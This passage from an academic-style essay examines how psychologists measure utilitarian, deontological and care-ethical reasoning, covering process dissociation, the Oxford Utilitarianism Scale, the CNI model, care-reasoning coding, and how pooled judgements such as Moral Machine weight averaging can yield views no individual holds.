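|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utilitarian | Always | Never | 1 | Undefined |
| A deontologist who allows killing to prevent several deaths | Always | Never | 1 | Undefined |
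| Someone who thinks killing is always wrong | Always | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Someone who never intervenes in anything | Always | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Someone indifferent to harm, who always intervenes | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

$D$ is undefined for the first two because the formula divides zero by zero. These two would disagree about whether to kill 50 people to save 52, which the utilitarian thinks is required. Everett and Kahane know of no evidence that lay people also think it is required.

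A utilitarian can also get a $U$ of 0 if she disagrees with the researchers about which outcome is better. Suppose she thinks that years of hard labour for a whole town is worse than the death of one baby. She then accepts the harm in both versions, and the formula gives her the same scores as the person in the last row.

### A scale with two halves

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, approached the problem by asking about moral claims instead of emergencies. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of them measure *impartial beneficence*:

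- People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them.
- Failing to help someone is as wrong as actively harming them.
- It's wrong to keep money that one doesn't really need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere.
- One should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone with kidney failure.
- One is morally required to sacrifice a leg if that's the only way to save another person's life in an emergency.

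The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*:

- It's right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means of helping several others.
- It's permissible to torture an innocent person to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds of people.
- A short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else can ensure people's well-being and happiness.
- Innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

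The researchers began with a much longer list of claims, which a panel of philosophers helped to review. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items that the same person tends to answer similarly, and found these two groups. In the general population, scores on the two were largely independent, so someone's score on one is of little use in predicting their score on the other.

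The two scores also correlated differently with other traits. People with more empathy, more identification with humanity and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Psychopathy was associated with higher scores on instrumental harm, and religiosity with higher scores on impartial beneficence. Dilemma studies so often made empathy look anti-utilitarian because they tested only instrumental harm, the part of utilitarianism that empathic people dislike.

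Adding the halves together hides all this. Someone who averages 6 on beneficence and 2 on harm has an overall average of 4.2 across the nine items, while someone with the opposite scores averages 3.8. A generous pacifist and a ruthless egoist could therefore get similar scores on a single utilitarian scale.

Among moral philosophers, by contrast, the two scores were closely associated, as one would expect if many of them derive their answers from a theory. The utilitarian principle supports both generosity to strangers and harming innocent people when that does more good, so those who accept it have a reason to connect the two that others lack.

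Kahane and colleagues considered asking lay people whether they accept utilitarianism, but decided against it. People often can't identify the principles behind their own judgements, and many who like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness change their minds when they learn what it would involve. Those who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract also don't tend to reject deontological ones. These worries apply in part to the scale, since most of its items are general statements. A person might agree that it's right to harm one innocent person to help several others, but still refuse to push the man off the footbridge.

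The link with religiosity raises another difficulty. A devout person who gives away most of her income because God commands charity will score high on impartial beneficence. Everett and Kahane acknowledge that people may also give impartial answers because they have weak attachments to their family or country, and suggest using process dissociation to distinguish them from people with a genuine concern for others. So the scale measures agreement with two parts of utilitarianism much better than trolley cases do, but it can't show whether a concern for well-being guides the answers.

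### Adding a preference for doing nothing

In the table above, the person who never intervenes gets the same scores as the opponent of all killing. In every dilemma used for process dissociation, causing harm means acting, so the scores can't distinguish reluctance to act from aversion to harm. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues introduced the *CNI model* in 2017 to separate the two. It has three parameters: sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to moral norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$).

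The model requires four versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the action in two versions and calls for it in the other two. An invented example involves a doctor with one patient. The last column shows how often an imaginary respondent says the doctor should act.

| Version | What the doctor's action would do | Norm favours | Outcome favours | Rate of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kill the patient and prevent an epidemic that would kill many people | Inaction | Action | 0.44 |
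| 2 | Kill the patient and spare many people a mild fever | Inaction | Inaction | 0.14 |
| 3 | Save the patient and give many people a mild fever | Action | Action | 0.79 |
| 4 | Save the patient and start an epidemic that will kill many people | Action | Inaction | 0.49 |

The model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability $C$. Failing that, the norm determines it with probability $N$. If neither does, the person favours inaction with probability $I$ and action with probability $1-I$. The probabilities of acting in the four versions are therefore

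$$\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)\\
P_2 &= (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)\\
P_3 &= C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)\\
P_4 &= (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).
\end{aligned}$$

For the respondent in the table, $C = P_1 - P_2 = 0.30$. The norm's effect is $P_3 - P_1 = 0.35$, and dividing it by $1-C$ gives $N = 0.50$. The second equation then gives $I = 0.60$. The model could be wrong, since it has only three parameters for four rates. It implies that $P_1 - P_2 = P_3 - P_4$, meaning that better consequences have the same effect whether the norm is for or against acting.

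Process dissociation would use only the first two versions. It would give $U = 0.86 - 0.56 = 0.30$, which is the same as $C$, and $D = 0.56/0.70 = 0.80$. In general,

$$D = N + (1-N)I,$$

so the "deontological" parameter is a mixture of respect for norms and reluctance to act. A person who cared nothing about norms but had an $I$ of 0.80 would get the same $D$ as this respondent.

### Objections to the CNI model

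In a detailed 2020 critique of the model, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin doubted that respondents see the cases as the researchers do. In versions 2 and 3, for example, the norm and the outcome are supposed to favour the same option, so anyone who chooses the other seems perverse. Some may be careless, but others may have a different view of which norm applies or which outcome is better. A utilitarian might think that enough mild fevers outweigh one death. The parameters depend heavily on these answers, so disagreements about the cases can look like differences in moral sensitivity.

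Baron and Goodwin also questioned whether norms should be separated from a preference for inaction. Many deontological rules are prohibitions, such as "do not kill", which people can obey by doing nothing. A preference for inaction may therefore be part of someone's deontology rather than a separate bias. They also questioned whether the published findings would hold if the model were changed.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied in the same year that the critics had misunderstood key parts of the model and had confused patterns of behaviour with the mental processes that explain them. They said that the critics' reanalyses hadn't used the CNI model, and that proper analyses gave consistent results across different specifications. This is a good answer to the question of whether one group has a higher $N$ than another, but it's less reassuring about what any particular value means.

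The order of the steps shows why. If norms come before consequences in the model, the same four rates give $N = 0.35$ and $C = 0.30/0.65 \approx 0.46$, while $I$ stays at 0.60. Both versions fit the imaginary respondent's answers perfectly, but norms matter more to her than consequences in the original version and less in the reordered one. Process dissociation has the same weakness. If aversion to harm comes first, Ruth's $U$ changes from 0.40 to 0.73 and her $D$ from 0.75 to 0.45. Her answers fit either order, and only evidence about how she reached them could show which is right, if she goes through anything like these steps at all.

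In 2023, Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested a different assumption, that each parameter in the CNI model stays constant across the versions of a dilemma. This implies that people are equally sensitive to consequences whether or not a norm conflicts with them. The four rates provide only one check on this assumption, and real differences could cancel out. To get enough data for a stricter test, they let people skip a dilemma. The assumption failed in both experiments. They also found that psychopathy fully accounted for differences between men and women that earlier studies had reported.

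A defender could reply that the option to skip changes the task by letting people avoid a decision they would normally have to make, so the failure concerns a slightly different kind of judgement. However, this reply makes the parameters look more like descriptions of how people answer a certain kind of question than stable features of their morality. Gawronski and Ng defended the wider programme in a 2025 review, "Beyond Trolleyology". They have a reasonable case that the model improves on counting how often people choose the sacrifice, since it can at least detect people who prefer not to act.

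### Does careful thought make people more utilitarian?

If people accept sacrifices because they weigh harms against benefits, as Greene's theory holds, there is more reason to call their answers utilitarian. Some studies have found that people accept fewer sacrifices under cognitive load, that is, while doing another mental task. Everett and Kahane doubt that this shows utilitarian reasoning, since it takes little effort to work out that five is more than one. People may need the effort to overcome a strong intuition, whatever they want to do instead, even if that is selfishly walking away from a train crash. In line with this, time pressure had no effect when the sacrifice would save 500 people instead of five.

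Gawronski, Conway and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the CNI model. They found that people under cognitive load had a stronger preference for inaction but were no less sensitive to consequences. If this is right, distracted people still weigh the outcomes, but reject the sacrifice because they are more reluctant to act.

It's also unclear whether the same thinking leads people to the generous half of utilitarianism. Everett and Kahane cite an experiment in which encouraging people to rely on intuition made them accept fewer sacrifices but didn't change their judgements about self-sacrifice or impartial concern. However, Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, extended process dissociation to cases in which people can sacrifice themselves. He linked utilitarian judgements in both kinds of case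 to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that first seems right. If other researchers confirm this, the two halves would share at least one cause. But reflection is a general habit that could just as easily lead a Kantian away from common sense.

### What to call the scores

Everett and Kahane recommend calling the acceptance of a sacrifice "pro-sacrificial", which implies nothing about motives. *Social class and moral judgment* (2024) similarly suggests renaming the process dissociation parameters, with $U$ becoming "outcome-maximization" and $D$ becoming "harm rejection". But *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* (2025) still uses the method to measure "utilitarian" and "deontological" inclinations in young people.

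One could defend the old names as harmless jargon, since Conway and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a judgement could be utilitarian. From lowest to highest, the judgement may merely agree with the theory, come from a calculation of total well-being, come from concern for the greater good in one context, come from a general concern for the greater good, or come from applying the theory itself. With these distinctions, researchers can call a callous person's judgement utilitarian without implying that the person is a utilitarian. Everett and Kahane reply that if agreement is enough, donating a kidney to a stranger deserves the name as much as pushing a man off a footbridge does. A report that empathy reduces "utilitarian judgement" would then be false unless it added "in sacrificial dilemmas".

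That objection seems decisive against using "utilitarian" without qualification for the number of sacrifices someone accepts. $U$ and $C$ are better measures of concern about outcomes, which is part of utilitarianism but also of nearly every other moral view. "Deontological" is no better as a name for $D$, because a follower of the doctrine of double effect, who allows some harmful side effects, would score lower than someone who is simply squeamish about all harm. The names of the Oxford subscales are more accurate because each refers to a single part of utilitarianism.

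None of these scores could justify calling a person a utilitarian without qualification. To qualify, she would have to score high on both halves of the Oxford scale and think it required, not just permissible, to sacrifice 50 people to save 52. She would also have to judge that the one person on the track should be sacrificed even if he were her brother, but not if the five had only a day to live.

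## Can survey answers or learned weights show care ethics?

A woman who would let five strangers die rather than sacrifice her brother isn't a utilitarian, but that doesn't make her a care ethicist. Care ethicists value attention to particular people, so they are interested in how she thought about her brother as well as what she chose. Surveys and fitted models mostly record choices, but psychologists have tried to measure care reasoning directly. Care ethics grew partly out of a dispute over how to score people's answers to dilemmas.

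### Kohlberg's stages and Gilligan's objection

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, which Compost Collective reproduces, a woman is dying of cancer and a druggist wants $2,000 for a dose of the drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, but he scored the reasons, not the verdict, so supporters and opponents of the theft could reach the same stage. His six stages run from avoiding punishment to reasoning from universal principles. Concern for the people close to you belongs to stage three, below respect for law and social order. Kohlberg's original subjects were all male, and some early studies placed women more often at stage three and men at stage four.

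Gilligan recalls in *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”* (2018) that some of Kohlberg's male students kept quiet about their own moral conflicts over the military draft because they knew how this scale worked. Talking about relationships and emotions would have sounded feminine and put them at a lower stage. She planned to interview them when they had to decide what to do about the draft, but President Nixon ended it in 1973. She turned instead to pregnant women who were considering abortion, which the Supreme Court had just legalised.

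In her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, Gilligan argued that Kohlberg had mistaken a different way of thinking for an immature one. She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy suggested a loan or some other alternative to stealing, and worried about what would happen to Heinz's wife if he went to prison. Amy's answer scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy had understood the problem as one about relationships that continue over time, and that the scale did not account for this.

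She also associated this way of thinking with women, although she wrote that its theme, not the speaker's gender, defined it. In 1984, the psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies that used Kohlberg's measures and found very few sex differences. His review is good evidence that the scale didn't generally give women lower scores. It can't show how often women or men reason as Amy did, because Kohlberg's measures didn't measure that.

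### From interviews to a moral theory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports that most accounts credit Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings with making care ethics a distinct theory in the mid-1980s. Noddings focused on the relation between the person who gives care and the person who receives it. The political theorist Joan Tronto later asked who does the work of caring in a society and who benefits from it. Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) applies the theory to law, markets and international relations as well as to families. Held thinks that sympathy and other emotions help to reveal what is right once people have reflected on them, and she denies that moral reasoning improves as it becomes more abstract.

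In *Care Ethics*, Collins reduces the theory to four claims. People should deliberate with sympathy and direct attention to concrete particulars. They should value and preserve relationships, and recognise weighty duties within them, to the extent that the relationships have value for the people in them. They should have caring attitudes. They should act with the intention of fulfilling others' interests, especially their needs. Much of this concerns attention, attitude and intention, which a verdict doesn't record. Collins adds that care ethics doesn't cover all of morality, and that duties arising from promises or contracts lie outside it. For many survey questions, then, the theory gives no verdict to compare with people's answers.

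### How researchers code care

In *Two Perspectives* (1983), Lyons developed two coding schemes for identifying care reasoning in interviews with children, adolescents and adults. One classifies whether people describe themselves as separate from others or connected to them. The other classifies the considerations they mention when explaining a moral decision as justice or care.

Mitchell Hamline's *Two moral frames chart a* (2026), a teaching handout based on Lyons's work, lists what counts as care: maintaining connections between people, promoting others' welfare, preventing harm to them and relieving their suffering. A utilitarian could also mention the last three. If anything distinguishes a care reasoner from a utilitarian, it is the handout's further condition that one responds to others in their own terms. A companion handout, Mitchell Hamline's *Reciprocity and Response chart a* (2026),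 contrasts the connected self with one whose relationships rest on roles, obligation and commitment. A father who says "I'm his dad, it's my job" therefore sounds less like a care reasoner than one who says "he was frightened", even if both did the same thing for their sons.

The Ethic of Care Interview measures how developed a person's care reasoning is. Participants discuss a conflict from their own lives and three set dilemmas, about an unplanned pregnancy, marital fidelity and looking after a parent. Skoe (2022), in *When I Read Carol Gilligan's In a Different Voice*, describes its five levels, each reflecting a more sophisticated understanding of how people depend on one another. The levels progress from looking after oneself, through putting others first, to balancing the two. A mother who always sacrifices herself therefore doesn't get the highest score, although she might if the interview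 measured only how much she gives.

*Measuring Care and Justice Moral Orientation* (Di Martino, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2018) adapts the Measure of Moral Orientation, a questionnaire that draws on Gilligan's theory, for use in Italy. Questionnaires are much cheaper than interviews, but respondents react to considerations that somebody else has written down. Researchers would find it hard to detect Amy's suggestion of a loan unless they had thought of it first.

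Interviews have their own weakness, because the reasons people give may not be what produced their judgements, as Mikhail's trolley cases suggest. A coded transcript shows which considerations a person finds natural to mention. This is some evidence of what guides them, and better evidence than a verdict alone, but someone who has learned to talk about relationships may still decide by applying rules.

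### What the meta-analysis found

*Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) is a meta-analysis of research on whether women and men reason differently. It included 160 reports on care and 95 on justice, according to Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care and men 0.19 higher on justice, both small differences. Hyde notes that distributions 0.20 standard deviations apart overlap by 85%. If care scores follow bell curves with the same spread for both sexes, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time.

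Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the results don't strongly support the claim that mainly women use the care orientation and mainly men use the justice orientation. Their conclusion seems right, and it is a serious problem for inferring a person's moral outlook from their gender. It doesn't show that there is only one kind of moral reasoning, since both women and men could use two kinds.

The idea that each person has one voice or the other also looks doubtful. When researchers interviewed college students about several dilemmas, both sexes used both kinds of consideration, and a dilemma's content strongly influenced the mix. A person may talk about care because one dilemma involves a sick parent, and about fairness because the next involves a contract. The study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16% of the variation between studies in the size of the gender difference for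 care and 17% for justice, so most of that variation remains unexplained.

The truth of care ethics as a moral theory doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Even if women and men had identical scores, Held and Noddings could still be right about what people owe to those who depend on them.

### The care/harm scale measures something else

Many studies report a "care" score that has little to do with Gilligan's care ethics. It comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. On this theory, moral judgement begins with quick intuitions of several kinds, such as care/harm, fairness and loyalty. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, explains that people answering the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how far they agree with general moral statements.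 A separate set of vignettes describes violations of each foundation for people to rate.

Three invented items in these formats show what a high score on care/harm would mean:

- How relevant to right and wrong is the amount of pain an act causes?
- Do you agree that people should try to reduce the misery in the world?
- How wrong is it for a girl to twist her little brother's arm until he cries?

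A utilitarian could give the top answer to all three items. She might also skip visits to her lonely mother in a nearby care home so that she can work overtime and give the money to a charity that relieves more suffering. Collins uses such a neglected mother to illustrate the care ethicist's view that responsibilities to relatives can be weightier than the same responsibilities to other people. None of the items would reveal this disagreement, and care ethicists would probably score high too, as would most Kantians.

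The same applies to language models. Oliver and colleagues gave the vignettes to six of them, and DeepSeek V-3 rated the care violations at 3.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model therefore rates cruelty and neglect as quite seriously wrong, but this isn't evidence for care ethics over any other theory that condemns them.

### One child, two strangers

Items about relatives are more promising because they ask about partiality, which care ethicists defend. Mara, the imaginary respondent who thought a parent could save their own child from drowning instead of two strangers, now has to make the choice herself, and she saves her child. There are at least four possible explanations:

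- *Care ethics*: her child needed her, and their relationship gave that need a compelling claim on her.
- *Special duty*: all parents have a duty to protect their own children, and it outweighs the general duty to help strangers.
- *Agent-relative consequentialism*: she ought to bring about the best outcome, but in her ranking of outcomes her child's life counts for more than two strangers' lives.
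- *Favouritism*: she wanted her child to live, and morality didn't come into it.

Held distinguishes care from special duty. She objects that the dominant theories recognise parents' ties to their children only where a universal rule permits or requires it, and argues that the claims of one's own child can be compelling regardless of universal principles. She also denies that people in caring relations are simply pursuing their own interests, because their interests are bound up with those of the people they care for.

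The table gives one further question for each pair of explanations, with the answers that simple versions of them predict.

| Explanations | Question for Mara | Predicted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care or special duty | Would you do the same for a neighbour's son you have looked after daily since he was a baby? | Care: yes. Parental duty: it gives no reason to |
| Care or agent-relative consequentialism | What if your child were an adult and shouted at you to save the others first? | Care: her wishes matter a great deal. Consequentialism: her life counts for as much as before |
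| Care or favouritism | Your child has a grazed knee and a stranger's child is bleeding badly. Whom do you help first? | Care: the stranger's child. Favouritism: your own |
| Special duty or agent-relative consequentialism | Would you kill one of your children if nothing else could save your other two? | Duty: no. Consequentialism: yes |
| Special duty or favouritism | Another mother saves her child and leaves yours to drown. Did she act wrongly? | Duty: no. Favouritism: it only matters that mine drowned |
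| Agent-relative consequentialism or favouritism | If you had felt like saving the strangers instead, would that have been wrong? | Consequentialism: yes. Favouritism: no |

The questions can rule out simple versions of the four explanations, but a defender could adjust any of them to fit the answers. For example, a consequentialist can rank outcomes so that killing one's own child is worse than losing two, and a believer in special duties can extend them to anyone who has brought up a child. Mara might also act from several of these considerations. Still, six answers would be far more informative than the original choice, which fits all four explanations.

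### Can a fixed rule express care?

Now suppose a researcher fits a decision rule to many choices like Mara's. The simplest version gives each group $A$ the value

$$V(A) = n_A + r\,k_A,$$

where $n_A$ is the number of people in the group, $k_A$ is how many of them are the decision-maker's relatives, and $r$ is the extra weight for a relative. If $r$ is 2, her child counts as three people. The rule saves the child over two strangers, is indifferent at three and saves the strangers if there are four.

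It would give the same answers about a son who had terrorised her for years, because it registers only that he is a relative. As Collins reports it, Held thinks that a child should honour their father because this particular father is worth honouring, for reasons that could be given only by describing their history in detail. A general condition such as "if he is your father" leaves those details out. Bernard Williams similarly argued that a man rescuing his wife has had one thought too many if he needs to think that she is his wife and that rules permit saving one's wife.

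The researcher could improve the rule by multiplying $r$ by a score for how valuable each relationship is to the people in it. This would fit Collins's view quite well, since she thinks relationships matter to the extent that they have such value. But somebody would have to work out the score before applying the formula. Scoring a relationship with an adult son who is sometimes cruel and sometimes desperate for help would take exactly the kind of attention that care ethicists recommend.

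Collins gives the best case for a codified version of care ethics. She separates deliberation from justification, much as utilitarians separate a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness, so a principle could justify an act even if the person who did it never consulted one. She also thinks principles have a place in deliberation. They help when someone sympathises equally with two people, and they rightly restrain sympathy when a nurse has to divide her time among patients. Noddings and Tronto accept some very general principles, such as that one should care, but regard them as too empty to justify particular acts. Collins replies with more informative ones. According to her *dependency principle*, you have a responsibility to fulfil someone's important unfulfilled interest if you can do so without too great a burden.

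That principle is informative but not very distinctive. The utilitarian Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer's principle is more demanding, but a survey respondent who agreed with one would probably agree with the other. Collins accepts that people who aren't care ethicists may endorse her four claims, and says that care ethics is distinctive because it combines them and treats them as central. It would be difficult to tell from a set of weights whether the claims are combined and treated as central in this way.

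A principle also differs from a learned decision rule. People have to use judgement to apply the phrases "important interest" and "too costly" in Collins's principle. A learned rule replaces that judgement with fixed features and numbers. So granting that care ethics can include principles doesn't imply that it can include rules like the one above.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) describes how Amazon rated its delivery drivers by algorithm and dismissed some of them by automatic email. One was a mother who had been hit financially by the pandemic and had earlier received a message in the company's app that she was doing a "great" job. The program could not determine why her rating had changed. An extra weight for mothers might have saved her job, but it would also have favoured a careless mother and would not have helped a driver with a sick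 father.

Virtue ethicists have argued for longer about whether ethics can be codified. John McDowell claimed in 1979 that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows, because applying the rules mechanically would sometimes give an answer that such a person could see was wrong. Rosalind Hursthouse pointed out that virtues do supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "don't do what is cruel". These positions are compatible, because only someone who can already recognise cruelty can follow the rule against it. Anyone who trains a model on examples of virtues relies on the labellers for that recognition. Collins regards virtue ethics as the closest mainstream theory to care ethics, though Held distinguishes them because virtue ethicists focus on individuals' dispositions and care ethicists on relationships.

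McDowell's argument allows for a rule that agrees with a caring person in every case tested so far. With enough features and parameters, a model could reproduce a very large number of her verdicts. That would support a claim of agreement, but a claim of guidance would require the model to respond to the particular person's situation as she does, even when their needs are unlike any in the data. A fixed bonus for relatives doesn't do this, and "partial to relatives" describes it more accurately than "caring". A care ethicist might still approve of a fixed rule for some purposes, such as sharing out a nurse's time, if people who had attended closely to the patients chose it and kept it under review.

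### Cases without names or histories

Most vignettes don't include the history of the people in them. The Moral Machine describes its characters only by type, and the driverless car has no relationship with any of them. A care ethicist would want to know who depends on whom, what the people need and whether anyone has asked them. Amy responded to Heinz's problem in much this way, but the Moral Machine's visitors couldn't ask questions. Researchers could let respondents request information before they answer and record what they ask for. They could also describe the same relative with different histories, to see whether respondents' judgements depend on kinship itself or on the relationship.

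Even detailed vignettes would miss what Collins calls caring attitudes. In her example, an old man named Frank needs someone to maintain his house. His son Sean does it out of deep and lasting concern for him, while a social worker, Wanda, would do it because it's her job. Wanda wouldn't like to see Frank hurt, but what happens to him affects her emotions and attention much less. Collins thinks Sean's help has a value for Frank that Wanda's lacks, even if Wanda is just as good at noticing what he needs.

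A survey could ask whether Sean's help is better than Wanda's. The answers would be evidence about whether people accept part of care ethics, but they wouldn't show which respondents resemble Sean. Wanda might agree with Held's book, and Sean might think that morality means following the Ten Commandments. To find out how either of them cares for Frank, a researcher would have to follow them for months and talk to Frank.

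## Can a group's pooled judgements express a theory that no member holds?

Few researchers can track the same person's moral judgements for months. Most collect a few answers from each of many people and combine them. The combined answers can form a pattern that no individual's answers show, so a theory may fit the pooled data without fitting anyone who contributed to them.

### Five thresholds

Suppose a population consists of five equal groups that disagree about when it's acceptable to kill one person to save others. The first four groups accept it if it saves at least 2, 5, 10 or 50 people respectively, and the fifth never accepts it. The last column of the table comes from fitting a standard logistic curve to the pooled acceptance rates, with the logarithm of the number saved as its only input.

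| People saved | Groups that accept | Pooled acceptance | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | 20% | 23% |
| 5 | First two | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | First three | 60% | 54% |
| 50 | First four | 80% | 82% |

If the curve described a single judge, that person would weigh the harm against the benefits, grow steadily more willing as the benefits increase, and be undecided at about eight lives. Nobody in the population judges this way. Everyone has a sharp cut-off, nobody is undecided about any case, and nobody's cut-off is eight. Only the first group answers as a utilitarian would, since losing one person to save two is already an improvement.

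More data could expose the mistake. If the sacrifice would save 1,000 people, the curve predicts 98% acceptance, but the true rate is still 80% because the fifth group never accepts. The researcher could also ask everyone the same question twice. If the sacrifice would save five people, members of this population always repeat their answers. In a population of identical people who each accept with a probability of 0.4, only 52% would answer the same way both times ($0.4^2 + 0.6^2$). But if each person answers only one question about saving five people, both populations produce an acceptance rate of 40%, and no statistical method can distinguish them.

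Majority verdicts work better than percentages here. A majority accepts the sacrifice when it saves 10 or 50 people and rejects it when it saves 2 or 5, which is the third group's view. But majority verdicts can also combine into a position that nobody holds.

### Three judges

Iris, Omar and Tess vote on three statements about a harmful act. The first two statements together imply the third.

| | This harm prevents a greater one | Harm that prevents a greater one is permissible | This harm is permissible |
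|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Tess | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Omar rejects the principle, and Tess accepts it but doubts that this harm prevents anything worse. But the majority's three answers contradict one another. A researcher who asked only about the principle would report that the group leans towards consequentialism, while one who asked only about the act might call the same group deontological.

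The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, even though most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma, and show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise in any group that has to decide connected questions. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition but all three oppose the sacrifice.

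List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume that at least two people judge at least two basic statements, along with the conjunction of these statements and its negation. Everyone's judgements are *complete* (they accept each statement or its negation), *consistent*, and *deductively closed* (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements also have these three properties while meeting three further conditions:

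- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it depends on this in the same way for every statement.

Franz Dietrich and List later proved a related theorem that also covers cases like the three judges', in which one statement links two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* sets out four conditions for the procedure. It must accept any rational individual judgements, produce complete and consistent group judgements, decide each statement only by people's views on that statement, and adopt whatever everyone agrees on. Only a dictatorship, which always copies one particular person's judgements,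 meets all four conditions.

A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it could vote on some statements first and derive the rest from the results. If the three judges vote on the first two statements, they have to accept that the harm is permissible, which is Iris's position. If they vote on the first and third, they have to reject the principle, as Omar does. If they vote on the second and third, they have to deny that the harm prevents a greater one, which is Tess's view. The judges' opinions are the same each time, so whoever chooses which statements to vote on determines which judge's view the group adopts.

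*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) avoids the impossibility by limiting how people disagree. Majority judgements are consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The five threshold groups can form such a line, which is why the majority's verdicts matched the third group's. The three judges can't form one, because each is alone in their answer to one of the statements and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

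### Averaging 1.3 million people

Researchers who fit a separate model to each person still have to combine the models if they want a single rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using answers from the Moral Machine. They wanted to automate ethical decisions without first settling which ethical principles are correct. Their data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

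They describe each outcome by 23 numbers, including how many characters of each type it involves and whether they are crossing legally. Person $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, and the probability that they choose outcome $x$ over outcome $z$ is

$$P_i(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. The method finds the weights that make each person's actual choices most probable and then averages them over all $N$ people:

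$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i.$$

When the car faces a new dilemma, it chooses the outcome with the highest total under the averaged weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues report that their averaged rule is 98.2% accurate when there are two options, falling to 95.1% when there are ten. Accuracy here is how often the rule agrees with a simulated vote in which the fitted models of individual people ranked the options and each option received more points the higher its rank. The figures therefore show that one averaged model usually gives the same result as 1.3 million individual models. They don't show that the individual models predicted people's judgements correctly, and the researchers point out that nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma.

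The individual models may be inaccurate. With 14 choices and 23 numbers per outcome, it's usually possible to find weights that reproduce every choice a person made, so a good fit is little evidence that the weights are right. In a simulation with only ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that the fitted weights gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per person and 92.4% after 100. They accept that 14 choices may be too few for truly accurate models.

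Averaging can create a new theory even when the model of each individual is perfect. Suppose 90% of people give every life a weight of 1 and don't mind whether the car swerves. The other 10% weigh lives in the same way but give swerving a weight of −20. The average weight for swerving is then −2, a mild reluctance that no one in the group has. Under the averaged rule, the car should swerve only to save more than two extra lives. Nobody accepts this rule, because 90% would swerve to save one extra life and the rest wouldn't swerve to save fewer than 21.

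The example also shows that people with larger weights have more influence on the average. Larger weights go with more consistent choices, so someone who answers decisively counts for more than someone who hesitates.

### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, remove this source of unequal influence by giving every person's list of weights the same length. They imagine a population of two groups, a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group agrees. They then ask how often the averaged rule gives the minority's answer when the groups disagree.

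One can picture each group's weights as an arrow. If the angle between the arrows is 0°, the groups agree about everything, and if it is 180°, they disagree about everything. When the possible cases are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins the following share of the disputed cases:

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}.$$

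The table applies this formula to a minority that makes up 30% of the population.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

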